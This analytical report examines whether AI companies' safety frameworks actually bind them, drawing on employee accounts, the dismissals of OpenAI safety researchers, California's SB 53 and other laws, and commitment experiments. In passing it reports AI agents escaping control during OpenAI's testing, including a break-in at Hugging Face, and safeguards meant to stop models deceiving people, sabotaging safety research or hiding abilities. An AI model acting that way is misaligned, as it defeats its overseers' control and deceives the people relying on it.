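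Anthropic's disclosure supports the prediction that companies report dangers more candidly when doing so has few consequences for them, since the company didn't have to pause or withdraw a model as a result. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low, which *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) links to the recent security incidents. The Next Web reports that senior staff disagreed over raising the estimate. They would probably have argued harder if the higher rating had required Anthropic to stop work.

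### Do soft goals do better than hard promises?

Anthropic reports completing six of the seven Roadmap goals it has closed. Its record on firmer promises looks worse. It dropped its promises to define ASL-4 in advance and to pause, and it left a gap in its ASL-3 safeguards for eleven months. This comparison is only weak evidence that Anthropic does better when its goals don't bind it.

A company can meet a larger share of its published safety goals by publishing only the easy ones. Suppose a company is working on ten safety tasks, with a 90% chance of finishing each of five easy ones on time and a 30% chance for each of five hard ones. If it publishes all ten as goals, it should expect to meet six, or 60%. If it publishes only the easy ones, it should expect to meet 90%, although its staff do the same work.

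Anthropic's list mixes routine tasks with less certain goals. Anthropic was highly confident that it would finish the data report and choose its security projects, which organizations can usually do. It was less sure of the jailbreak goal and parts of the constitution goal. It met the first and retired the second, but two cases are too few to support any conclusion.

Anthropic also grades itself and can move the dates, but a company can do much the same with a firm promise by changing its wording. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. According to The Next Web, the threshold had covered models that could "significantly help" certain attackers, and now covers those that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In August, Anthropic reported that its models might give such attackers significant help but did not meet the new threshold.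 Under the old wording, it might have had to report that its models had crossed the threshold, but a count of broken promises would not include this case.

Mowshowitz now takes such thresholds seriously but not literally. He expects a company to change or work around a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects the company to treat a model that seems dangerous as having crossed the threshold, even if it technically falls short. He thinks companies have mostly made good release decisions this way, but he would still prefer them to make some real sacrifices to follow their rules.

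Some firm promises can't be counted as kept or broken. Anthropic removed its pause commitment without ever reporting a situation that triggered it. The Roadmap goals, by contrast, all have dates, so each will eventually be met or missed.

Whether a company calls something a goal or a commitment seems to affect follow-through less than how hard it is to do and who can check it. Anthropic had a duty to publish its Risk Reports, but it published both on time because publishing a report is fairly easy and anyone would notice if it were missing. For similar reasons, all 16 companies in the White House study described their models' capabilities, while few could show how they protected the weights.

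Anthropic could make its next results more convincing without making the goals binding. The Long-Term Benefit Trust already sees the unredacted Roadmap, so it could grade the goals due in January 2027 itself or appoint someone outside the company to do it.

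## What employees and former employees report

Employees can sometimes see why a team started a piece of work and whether it would have done so without a framework. Outsiders can't, although they can check whether a company published a report on time. Several employees have spoken publicly, though most had money, a career or a reputation at stake.

### How a target organised Anthropic's staff

Holden Karnofsky has given the most detailed account. He started advising Anthropic on its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) about a year after the company adopted it, and joined full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy. He believes that without "something very much like the RSP", Anthropic's models would not resist jailbreaks for biological and chemical weapons as well as they do.

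He says the researchers who developed the classifiers prioritized them largely because of the policy. But much of the work came later. Engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products and keep them fast and cheap to run. Other staff handled complaints from customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, decided who deserved an exemption, and made sure partners selling Anthropic's models ran the same classifiers. These people had different managers and priorities, and they disagreed about what was dangerous.

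The Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with many of these departments and took part in decisions that might weaken the protection. Karnofsky thinks that otherwise some teams would have made jailbreaks a priority and others would not, leaving the whole system weak. He is still unsure whether the goal was worth the effort.

When Anthropic activated ASL-3, its staff wrote a report explaining to the board and the public why they thought the safeguards met the standard. Karnofsky, who worked on it, says that gathering the information in one place gave the company a much better idea of its biggest weaknesses. The report later worked somewhat like a mild commitment. When someone proposed exempting a customer or changing a classifier, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. He thinks this discouraged changes that increased risk but still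 let the company make them when it had a good reason.

That habit works only for changes that staff notice, and for eleven months nobody noticed that the classifiers were off on the contractor platforms. Writing the report may have exposed many weak points, as Karnofsky says, but it did not expose this large gap.

Karnofsky's account of security is more mixed. He says the policy led Anthropic to expand its security work and concentrate on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data could leave its systems. But staff disagreed about what the ASL-3 standard required. Some thought it meant that even a skilled colleague with authorised access should be unable to steal the model weights, while others thought it did not cover such people. Karnofsky considers the broader requirement unrealistic in the time available. He thinks Anthropic probably met the narrower one even without the limits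 on outgoing data.

Anthropic has been suspected of breaching its old security standard before it changed the wording in May 2025. Its own employees might have disagreed about whether it was in breach, depending on how they read the rule. A promise can't bind a company very tightly if the people carrying it out disagree about what it requires.

### Preparing for ASL-4

Work on the next level went badly. Staff generally understood that level to require protection from state-backed attackers, which Anthropic later stopped promising. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years.

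Karnofsky says work at this level lacked the urgency of the ASL-3 work. Staff felt they could either try long shots, which would probably waste a lot of effort, or improve security gradually and hope the requirements would not apply soon. The second option amounts to ignoring the target. The threat of a pause was strongest at this level, yet by his account it produced less focused work than the ASL-3 target had.

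He also doubts that the threat of a pause explains the old policy's success. He did not see people drop every other objective to meet its safety goals. In his view, the policy worked mainly because everyone knew the company had publicly declared a goal and its leaders supported it, so anyone who endangered the goal met resistance. He expects embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews to keep the Roadmap's goals on track in the same way. He concedes that this is a weaker incentive than the prospect of stopping training, and reports that colleagues have debated whether it will be enough.

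In the same post, Karnofsky predicted that no leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. Nine months later, Eadicicco (2026) reported a release pause in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. No rule seems to have required the pause, so it doesn't refute his prediction, but the company was evidently more willing to hold models back than a reader of his post might have guessed.

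### What staff told outsiders

Other employees had described the old policy in much stronger terms. Oliver Habryka says Anthropic staff told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast", like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. According to Mowshowitz, staff also told Habryka that they aimed to withstand state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they could not.

In a public exchange in 2023, a critic complained that Anthropic's policy did not make clear when the company would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the pause commitment, and called such criticism "exceedingly lazy". He also thought there was a substantial chance the policy would one day force a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on that question, and by April 2026 the market's probability was about zero.

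Hubinger defended his comment after Anthropic dropped the commitment. He said he had been answering the claim that the policy contained no clear conditions, and had never argued that the conditions could not change. He said he had always expected such policies to work mainly by becoming law, and since he now thought this extremely unlikely, he agreed that people should trust them less. Critics replied that the policy had left out the most important condition, which was whether Anthropic's leaders still thought a pause was a good idea.

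Hubinger's reply is a fair reading of his own words, since the 2023 text did state when Anthropic would pause. But someone who asks when a company will stop usually wants to know what it will do, and his answer would have made most people more confident about that than they should have been.

Ruben Bloom, another critic, said that in 2022 Anthropic employees justified their work to him by saying the company would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. By his account, after the company had done so, they pointed to the scaling policy instead. Karnofsky said he could not recall hearing such promises first-hand, and asked who had promised what and who had relied on it.

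These reports are good evidence that some staff believed the policy was binding, or wanted others to believe it, but weak evidence that it was binding. That belief may still help explain the ASL-3 work, because an engineer who expects a missed deadline to stop the next training run has a reason to hurry, even if the company would actually rewrite the rule. The effect is hard to repeat once staff have seen their employer withdraw a promise.

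Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, thought the commitments in the new version still had "some heft", partly because outsiders could verify more of them.

### Hurried tests and departures at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was less than five months old when the company launched GPT-4o in May 2024. In July, *The Washington Post* reported that some safety staff had felt pressured to rush the new testing procedure to meet a launch date OpenAI's leaders had already chosen. One unnamed person said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. A member of the preparedness team confirmed that staff had squeezed the tests into about a week. That person thought the tests were sufficient but said the company was rethinking how it ran them. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

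If the account is accurate, OpenAI carried out its procedure but left little chance for the result to change the release date. That is evidence against the view that frameworks work as binding commitments. It is weaker evidence against the view that they work as planning exercises, because staff learned from the rush that they needed more time.

Jan Leike had resigned two days after the launch. He had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Ten months earlier, OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Leike did not accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework.

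Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He told *The New York Times* that an earlier safety board, which OpenAI shared with Microsoft, had rarely seemed to slow anything down.

Kokotajlo also refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, which would have barred him for life from criticising the company. He expected his refusal to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After journalists reported the terms in May, OpenAI dropped them, released most former staff from their promises, and said it had never taken back anyone's shares. The earlier silence of former staff is therefore poor evidence that they were satisfied.

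In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticizing the companies over safety, to set up anonymous channels to boards and regulators, and not to punish people who go public after other channels fail. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the dangers were not yet regulated. An employee who saw a company quietly break its own framework in 2024 might therefore have had no illegal activity to report.

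### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in the autumn of 2026. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) connects the three researchers with the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

Korbak said OpenAI told him that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the break-in. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The researchers' open letter said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). He believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

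OpenAI replied that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say which information or which policies, so outsiders can't tell whether the three leaked something OpenAI had good reason to protect or did what their jobs required.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that the fired researchers sent a letter to several oversight bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group. They warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company. Five weeks later, OpenAI announced that METR and three other organisations would do so. The announcement is reassuring about the promise, but it doesn't show whether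 staff talk to those monitors as freely as they would have before the dismissals.

This matters to the view that frameworks are binding because employees are among the people most likely to reveal a broken promise. If employees were too afraid to report a violation, and Alder's chance of being caught fell from 50% to below 30% as a result, secretly breaking its rule would cost Alder less than waiting three months.

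### Resignations from Anthropic and the call for pacing

Employees can also punish a company for rewriting its promises by resigning. The $400 million that Alder expected a revision to cost included departures. The best-known resignations of 2026 offer little evidence that Anthropic's staff punished the company this way after it dropped its pause commitment.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned about two weeks before the company published version 3.0 of its policy. He had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. In his resignation letter, he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Hawley (2026), in *A 'World in Peril'*, takes this to refer to both Sharma and Anthropic. Futurism's *Doom and Gloom* called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics", and the complaint is too general to attribute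 to the policy.

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on the early stages of model training, left Anthropic in September, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* linked his departure to the abandoned commitment, but Coxon himself did not. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that the race would eventually push companies to "skip steps in the oversight process".

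Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, so he had little reason to flatter the company. His statement is therefore more convincing than the same words from a spokesman. But he had worked there for only four months and may not have seen the decisions that mattered.

Some who stayed agreed with much of what he said. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Fortune (2026) quotes another Anthropic employee, Marks, as saying that his colleagues are more concerned the more senior they are. Hubinger's remark seriously qualifies the view that frameworks work as planning exercises. Three years of writing and revising a framework had helped Anthropic prepare for novices seeking biological weapons, but had not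 given it a plan for the danger that worries many of its staff most.

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Many of them presumably doubted that company promises would be enough, though a person can value a framework and still want governments involved. The letter also isn't evidence of what most staff think, because even if every signatory had worked at Anthropic, they would have been only about a fifth of the more than 5,000 people it employed by November.

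### How much weight each account can bear

| Account | What it supports | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky on ASL-3 | Planning, helped by a forcing function | He works for Anthropic and led the rewrite |
| Karnofsky on ASL-4 | Neither: the threat did not produce a workable plan | He was arguing for dropping these requirements |
| Anthropic staff who called the policy binding | Binding, but only as a belief | They were defending their employer and their choice to work there |
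| OpenAI staff on GPT-4o | Planning, done in a hurry; evidence against binding | Most were anonymous |
| Leike and Kokotajlo | Neither directly | Both left before OpenAI rated any model High |
| The three dismissed researchers | Neither directly, but relevant to whether breaches come to light | They and OpenAI dispute the facts |
| Sharma and Coxon | Neither | Neither described a decision made under the policy |
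| The two open letters | Neither: the signatories wanted outside protection or action | People chose whether to sign |

Current staff have a lot to lose. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and later fell towards $1 trillion. A 0.001% stake would have been worth about $17.6 million at the end of that first day. Karnofsky also has a family interest, since he is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder.

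Former employees' public accounts have a different bias, because people who quit over safety are more likely to speak publicly than those who leave for better pay. Some also go to competitors, as Leike did when he joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving. Nolan interviewed three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic, who said it had at times struggled to preserve its safety culture as it grew. They may well be right, but five interviews can't show how common that view is.

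Karnofsky's most useful evidence is about ordinary events, such as colleagues objecting that they would have to explain a change. Many employees could contradict him if he had invented these events. His claim that the threat of a pause had little effect deserves more doubt, because it is harder to check and supports the policy change he was defending.

### What a staff survey should ask

A survey could test that claim by asking staff to name the last piece of work they started, stopped or rescheduled because of the framework, and to say what they would have done otherwise. It should then ask whether they expected a late safeguard to lead to a delay, an exception or a new rule. If teams that expected a delay started earlier than other teams with equally difficult work, the threat of delay probably influenced them.

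Staff should also explain in their own words what the current safeguards require, which would reveal disagreements like the one over ASL-3 security. People who run tests could say whether anyone has asked them to repeat a test or soften a conclusion after an inconvenient result, and whether this has also happened after convenient results. Everyone should say whether they have kept a concern to themselves, and why.

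Hubinger's 2023 forecast is valuable because he made it before anyone knew the outcome. Afterward, people tend to remember their expectations as closer to what happened than they were. Researchers could collect similar forecasts from employees every six months and compare them with what the company later did.

An outside organisation would have to run the survey, keep the answers anonymous, and include people who had left in the past two years. At a company of 5,000, a random sample of 400 would estimate the share holding a view to within about five percentage points if nearly everyone replied. With 16 people, the number Anthropic surveyed about automated research, the margin would be about 25 points. Perhaps only a few dozen people see threshold decisions closely, so researchers should try to interview all of them rather than a sample, and the company would have to waive their confidentiality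 duties for the interviews.

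## What changed when law made frameworks enforceable

Hubinger expected company frameworks to work mainly by becoming law, and in a limited sense they became law on January 1, 2026, when California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect. The state can now fine a large AI company for breaking its own framework. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later. The European Union's Code of Practice describes how developers can meet the safety duties in the AI Act. If lack of enforcement was the only reason frameworks failed to bind companies, these laws should have made a visible difference.

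### What the rules require

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework must address catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident.

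SB 53 requires the framework to cover ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside testing and the company's internal use of its models, but the company only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. The law sets no capability threshold and no minimum safeguard. If Alder wrote that it would consider outside testing where useful, California could enforce only the commitment to consider it. Alder could also change the text if it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

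Some duties apply regardless of what the company's framework says. The company must publish a report with each new model, send the state regular summaries of any assessments of the risk from internal use, and report critical safety incidents. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance, though honest and reasonable mistakes are exempt.

SB 53 also protects employees who assess these risks. Breaking a framework is now illegal in itself, and the company may not punish a covered employee for reporting a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power over the matter. Outside evaluators such as METR are not on that list, so this protection might not have helped Korbak, who said OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR.

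| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| Enforcer | California's Attorney General | New York's Attorney General, with a state financial regulator | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
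| Framework | Describe an approach to ten subjects, and follow it | Describe "in detail" how the company handles the same subjects, and follow it | Cover four named dangers, define acceptable risk, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

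California's legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it. They lowered the maximum fine from $10 million and limited some categories of critical incident to those that cause actual harm, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. A loss of control now counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model's deception of its developer can count without an injury, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke deception and materially raises catastrophic risk. OpenAI might therefore have had no duty under SB 53 to report the break-in at Hugging Face.

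New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. She had complained that the original bill lacked "adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The final version closely follows California's law. It requires more detail, however, and lets the financial regulator write further rules (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). The law firm Davis Polk notes that the act lacks California's whistleblower protections and that a December 2025 executive order from President Trump raised the possibility of federal lawsuits against state AI laws.

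The European rules go furthest. A developer that signs the Code must decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, and may develop, release or use a model only if the risk is within that level. The developer chooses the level, but it must justify its choice to the AI Office and cover all four of the Code's dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. METR (2025) wrote an example framework based mainly on the Code. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the AI Act's underlying duties still apply to it.

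### How much the fines add

A month's delay costs Alder $100 million, so a $1 million fine equals what it would lose in about seven hours. New York's $3 million fine for a repeated violation is less than it would lose in a day. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, so a court could reach a larger sum by counting each day separately, but the fine alone would not keep Heron off the market.

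A company that earned $17 billion every quarter, the amount Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026, would face a maximum European fine of about $2 billion. That is twice what Alder expected to lose if outsiders discovered a breach.

SB 53 might still matter if it made the discovery of violations more likely. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The new whistleblower protection helps, but nobody has a routine right to inspect a company's test results.

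The law does even less to stop a company from rewriting its rule. SB 53 seems to let Alder loosen its framework on Monday, release Heron on Tuesday and publish the justification within the month. Anthropic said in December 2025 that companies' transparency commitments now "can't be abandoned quietly" (quoted in Wu 2025, *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law*). That is accurate, but a company can still abandon its safety commitments if it does so publicly.

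### One document for the law, another for ambition

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalize what it and many other developers already did. It published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, although the simplest way to comply would have been to submit its existing framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it kept as a voluntary document. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect.

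OpenAI identifies the new document as its framework under SB 53, so the legal duty to comply applies most clearly to that text. The two documents overlap but differ on several points that would matter in a dispute.

| | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage |
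| Dangers with settled levels | Biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Much the same, with provisional levels for other losses of control and none for manipulation |
| A model whose remaining risk is too high | No release until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | The same |
| A model at the highest level | OpenAI halts development until it has specified safeguards | No separate rule |
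| A careless rival | OpenAI may lower its requirements, on conditions | No such clause |
| Outside experts | OpenAI consults them where it thinks this warranted and feasible | OpenAI "may" consult them |

The compliance document defines its top level for cyberattacks in almost the same words as the voluntary framework uses for Critical, the level that Astra reached. But the rule on halting development, which OpenAI arguably bent that August, appears only in the voluntary framework. A prosecutor would have to argue that the two documents form a single framework to call this a breach of SB 53. OpenAI's own wording gives that argument some support, because it says the documents "together describe" its practices and refers readers to the older, voluntary one for details of who approves a release. The ban on misleading statements covers the voluntary document whether or not the two count as one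 framework.

Legal duties also led OpenAI to cover persuasion again, after dropping it in 2025. The European Code names harmful manipulation, so the new document includes a section on it. OpenAI calls its approach there "exploratory" and defines no levels. It argues that monitoring after release addresses this danger better than testing before release.

Something similar happened at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's announcement, its compliance framework covers cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological threats, and sorts models into tiers for each. Two months later, the company removed these threats from its Responsible Scaling Policy. So when it withheld its Mythos models, it had written tiers for cyberattack ability, but they were in the compliance framework rather than the policy most outsiders were reading. The Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary, had also contained the pause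 commitment. Anthropic withdrew that commitment less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, and it probably never became a legal duty.

### Did enforceability make promises vaguer?

In 2025 a commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* predicted that liability for misleading statements would make companies avoid talking about catastrophic risk. That hasn't happened so far. After SB 53 took effect, OpenAI gave an early warning about Astra, and Anthropic used its August Risk Report to admit lapses.

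The prediction fits the evidence better if it is about promises. OpenAI's enforceable text leaves out the promise that would be hardest to keep, which is to halt development. It mentions that OpenAI has treated unclear results as positive in the past, but does not commit OpenAI to doing so in the future. However, the text has no clause that loosens OpenAI's obligations if rivals are careless, and it applies to smaller disasters. SaferAI's 2025 scores show that companies also wrote vaguely before any law could punish them.

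The public document is only a summary of the framework OpenAI prepared under the European Code. The full version may be more precise, in which case the AI Office can hold OpenAI to promises that the public can't read.

The evidence fits the narrower claim that enforceability led both companies to separate what they must do from what they hope to do. This lets a company experiment with ambitious rules in the voluntary document without risking a fine. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. But many people will assume that the better-known, stricter document is the legally enforceable one.

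### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cyberattacks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had not applied the safeguards against misalignment that its Preparedness Framework required at that level. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that these safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

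OpenAI replied that it needed them only if High cyberattack ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on indirect tests. OpenAI also called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model.

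Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release, and pointed out that an earlier, weaker model had already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI may have read its own rule correctly. But if a company can decide what a rule means on the day it applies, the rule hardly constrains the company, however large the fine. No judge seems to have decided how to interpret a framework. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but a framework isn't a contract. California's Attorney General would not say whether his office was investigating.

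The complaint relied on the Preparedness Framework because OpenAI had not yet published its compliance document. OpenAI published that document in May, with no equivalent of the disputed rule, so a similar complaint about a later model would be harder to bring. The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI wanted this result.

SB 53 excuses honest mistakes in what a company says, but not failures to follow its framework. This distinction could matter for Anthropic, whose biological classifiers stayed off on its contractors' platforms until April 2026, more than three months after SB 53 took effect. Anthropic apparently believed the classifiers were running, so its assurances were probably honest mistakes. Their absence could still be a violation if Anthropic promised them in its compliance framework without exempting contractors.

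### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents, but it based the case on older law. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful business practices, and breaking SB 53 would be unlawful.

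The state had good reasons to prefer the older statutes. SB 53 provides only for fines, but the state wants both money and a court order to stop the risky activity, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). A nuisance claim also doesn't depend on what OpenAI wrote in its framework.

Part of the case does concern OpenAI's promises. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight, while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If a court agrees, it could punish OpenAI for misleading safety assurances without ruling on SB 53. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major lab had found. The spokesperson added that OpenAI took misalignment seriously and would keep working with the state.

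In August, MLex (2026) had reported doubts about whether consumer-protection law suits accidents in internal tests, since nobody was buying the models involved. California appears to answer that OpenAI misled its customers about how it ran those tests. That theory would apply to many of the statements in a safety framework.

The investigation also shows how hard it is to verify compliance. The state served a subpoena in September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI responded mainly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. It admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents.

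### What companies tell customers and investors

Other authorities are relying on general laws against deception. In June, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under the state's deceptive trade practices law. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, Florida claims that OpenAI launched ChatGPT deceptively and disregarded safety warnings. The case concerns harm to users, such as self-harm and addiction, not a capability threshold.

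The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law nationally, has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News (2026) in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly asked for documents on incidents and safeguards. Axios reported later in October that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that Anthropic warned of significant costs and possible changes to how it designs its models. The inquiry gives both companies a reason to check that their safety claims are true, even though it is not an accusation.

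Anthropic accepted a further kind of liability when it described its safety policy in its share prospectus. Under US securities law, buyers can sue over a material falsehood or omission in a prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The usual statutory protection for forecasts doesn't cover a company's first public sale of shares. These rules may help explain why Anthropic told investors that it had met its automated-research threshold, a finding that rested partly on a forecast.

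Investors can sue under securities law if a company misleads them about its safety policy, whereas only the Attorney General can seek fines under SB 53 when a company violates its framework. But securities law doesn't require the policy to be strong, and Anthropic could comply by warning investors that it might change its safety rules at any time.

### Which promises now bind

SB 53 now requires large developers in California to publish a framework and explain material changes to it. OpenAI's statement that it does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable also has legal force, because it is part of the framework OpenAI named under the law. But OpenAI decides what risk is acceptable, so to prove a violation, the state would probably have to show that OpenAI skipped its own process or released a model that the process had rejected.

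The same promise is more binding in Europe, where the Code itself requires it and the AI Office can question the company's standard. It is not yet clear whether the office would reject a leading developer's own standard while a popular product was awaiting release.

OpenAI may have made another binding commitment in 2025, in the agreement under which California cleared its corporate restructuring. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a POLITICO report, says the agreement requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. If that is right, OpenAI can't remove the review by editing its safety framework, though the committee may still approve the model.

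No American law yet requires a developer to pause at a threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for rules that go beyond their own frameworks. OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to require monitoring and stronger security while companies train and test models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes the head of an AI company who thought these requirements might protect the public and also burden OpenAI's smaller competitors. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes giving governments the power to block dangerous releases.

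Courts have not yet decided whether a company can prevent enforcement of its strictest promises by putting them in a separate document, or whether it may loosen a rule and release a model before publishing the change. California's first annual reports on safety incidents and on whistleblowers' complaints are due from January 1, 2027. The reports will combine and anonymise the cases, so they may show that companies broke their frameworks without identifying the companies.

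## Experiments on commitments and plans

Economists and psychologists offer a binding promise or a planning exercise to randomly chosen people, then compare them with people who did not get the offer. Nobody can run the same test on Anthropic, because there is no copy of the company without a safety framework.

### Deposits, locks and deadlines

*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) describes a trial with 2,000 smokers in the Philippines. A bank offered 781 of them a savings account that they could pay into for six months but not withdraw from. At the end they took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the money to anyone who passed and otherwise gave it to charity.

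Only 83 people (11%) signed up, although nearly three-quarters of those who got the offer said they wanted to stop smoking at some point. They deposited an average of about $11, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in that time, and 66% of them failed the test at six months. But in a surprise test a year after the offer, when no money was at stake, smokers who had received it were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than smokers who had not. The range depends partly on how the researchers counted people who didn't take the test. Karlan and Zinman disclosed that Karlan was president of a company that offers such contracts online and that Zinman advised it.

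The same bank had earlier tried a milder restriction (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin 2005, *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*). It offered 710 clients an account that blocked withdrawals until a date or savings amount they chose, and 28% accepted. After a year, average savings among all clients offered the account, including those who declined, had grown by about $8 more than in the control group. That difference equaled 82% of their starting savings.

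This trial also tested planning without a lock. Marketers visited another group of clients and had them write down a savings goal, but did not offer them the account. These clients did not save clearly more than the control group. The average difference in savings between them and the clients offered the lock was also too noisy to be conclusive, but clients offered the lock were 6.4 percentage points more likely to increase their savings by over 20%.

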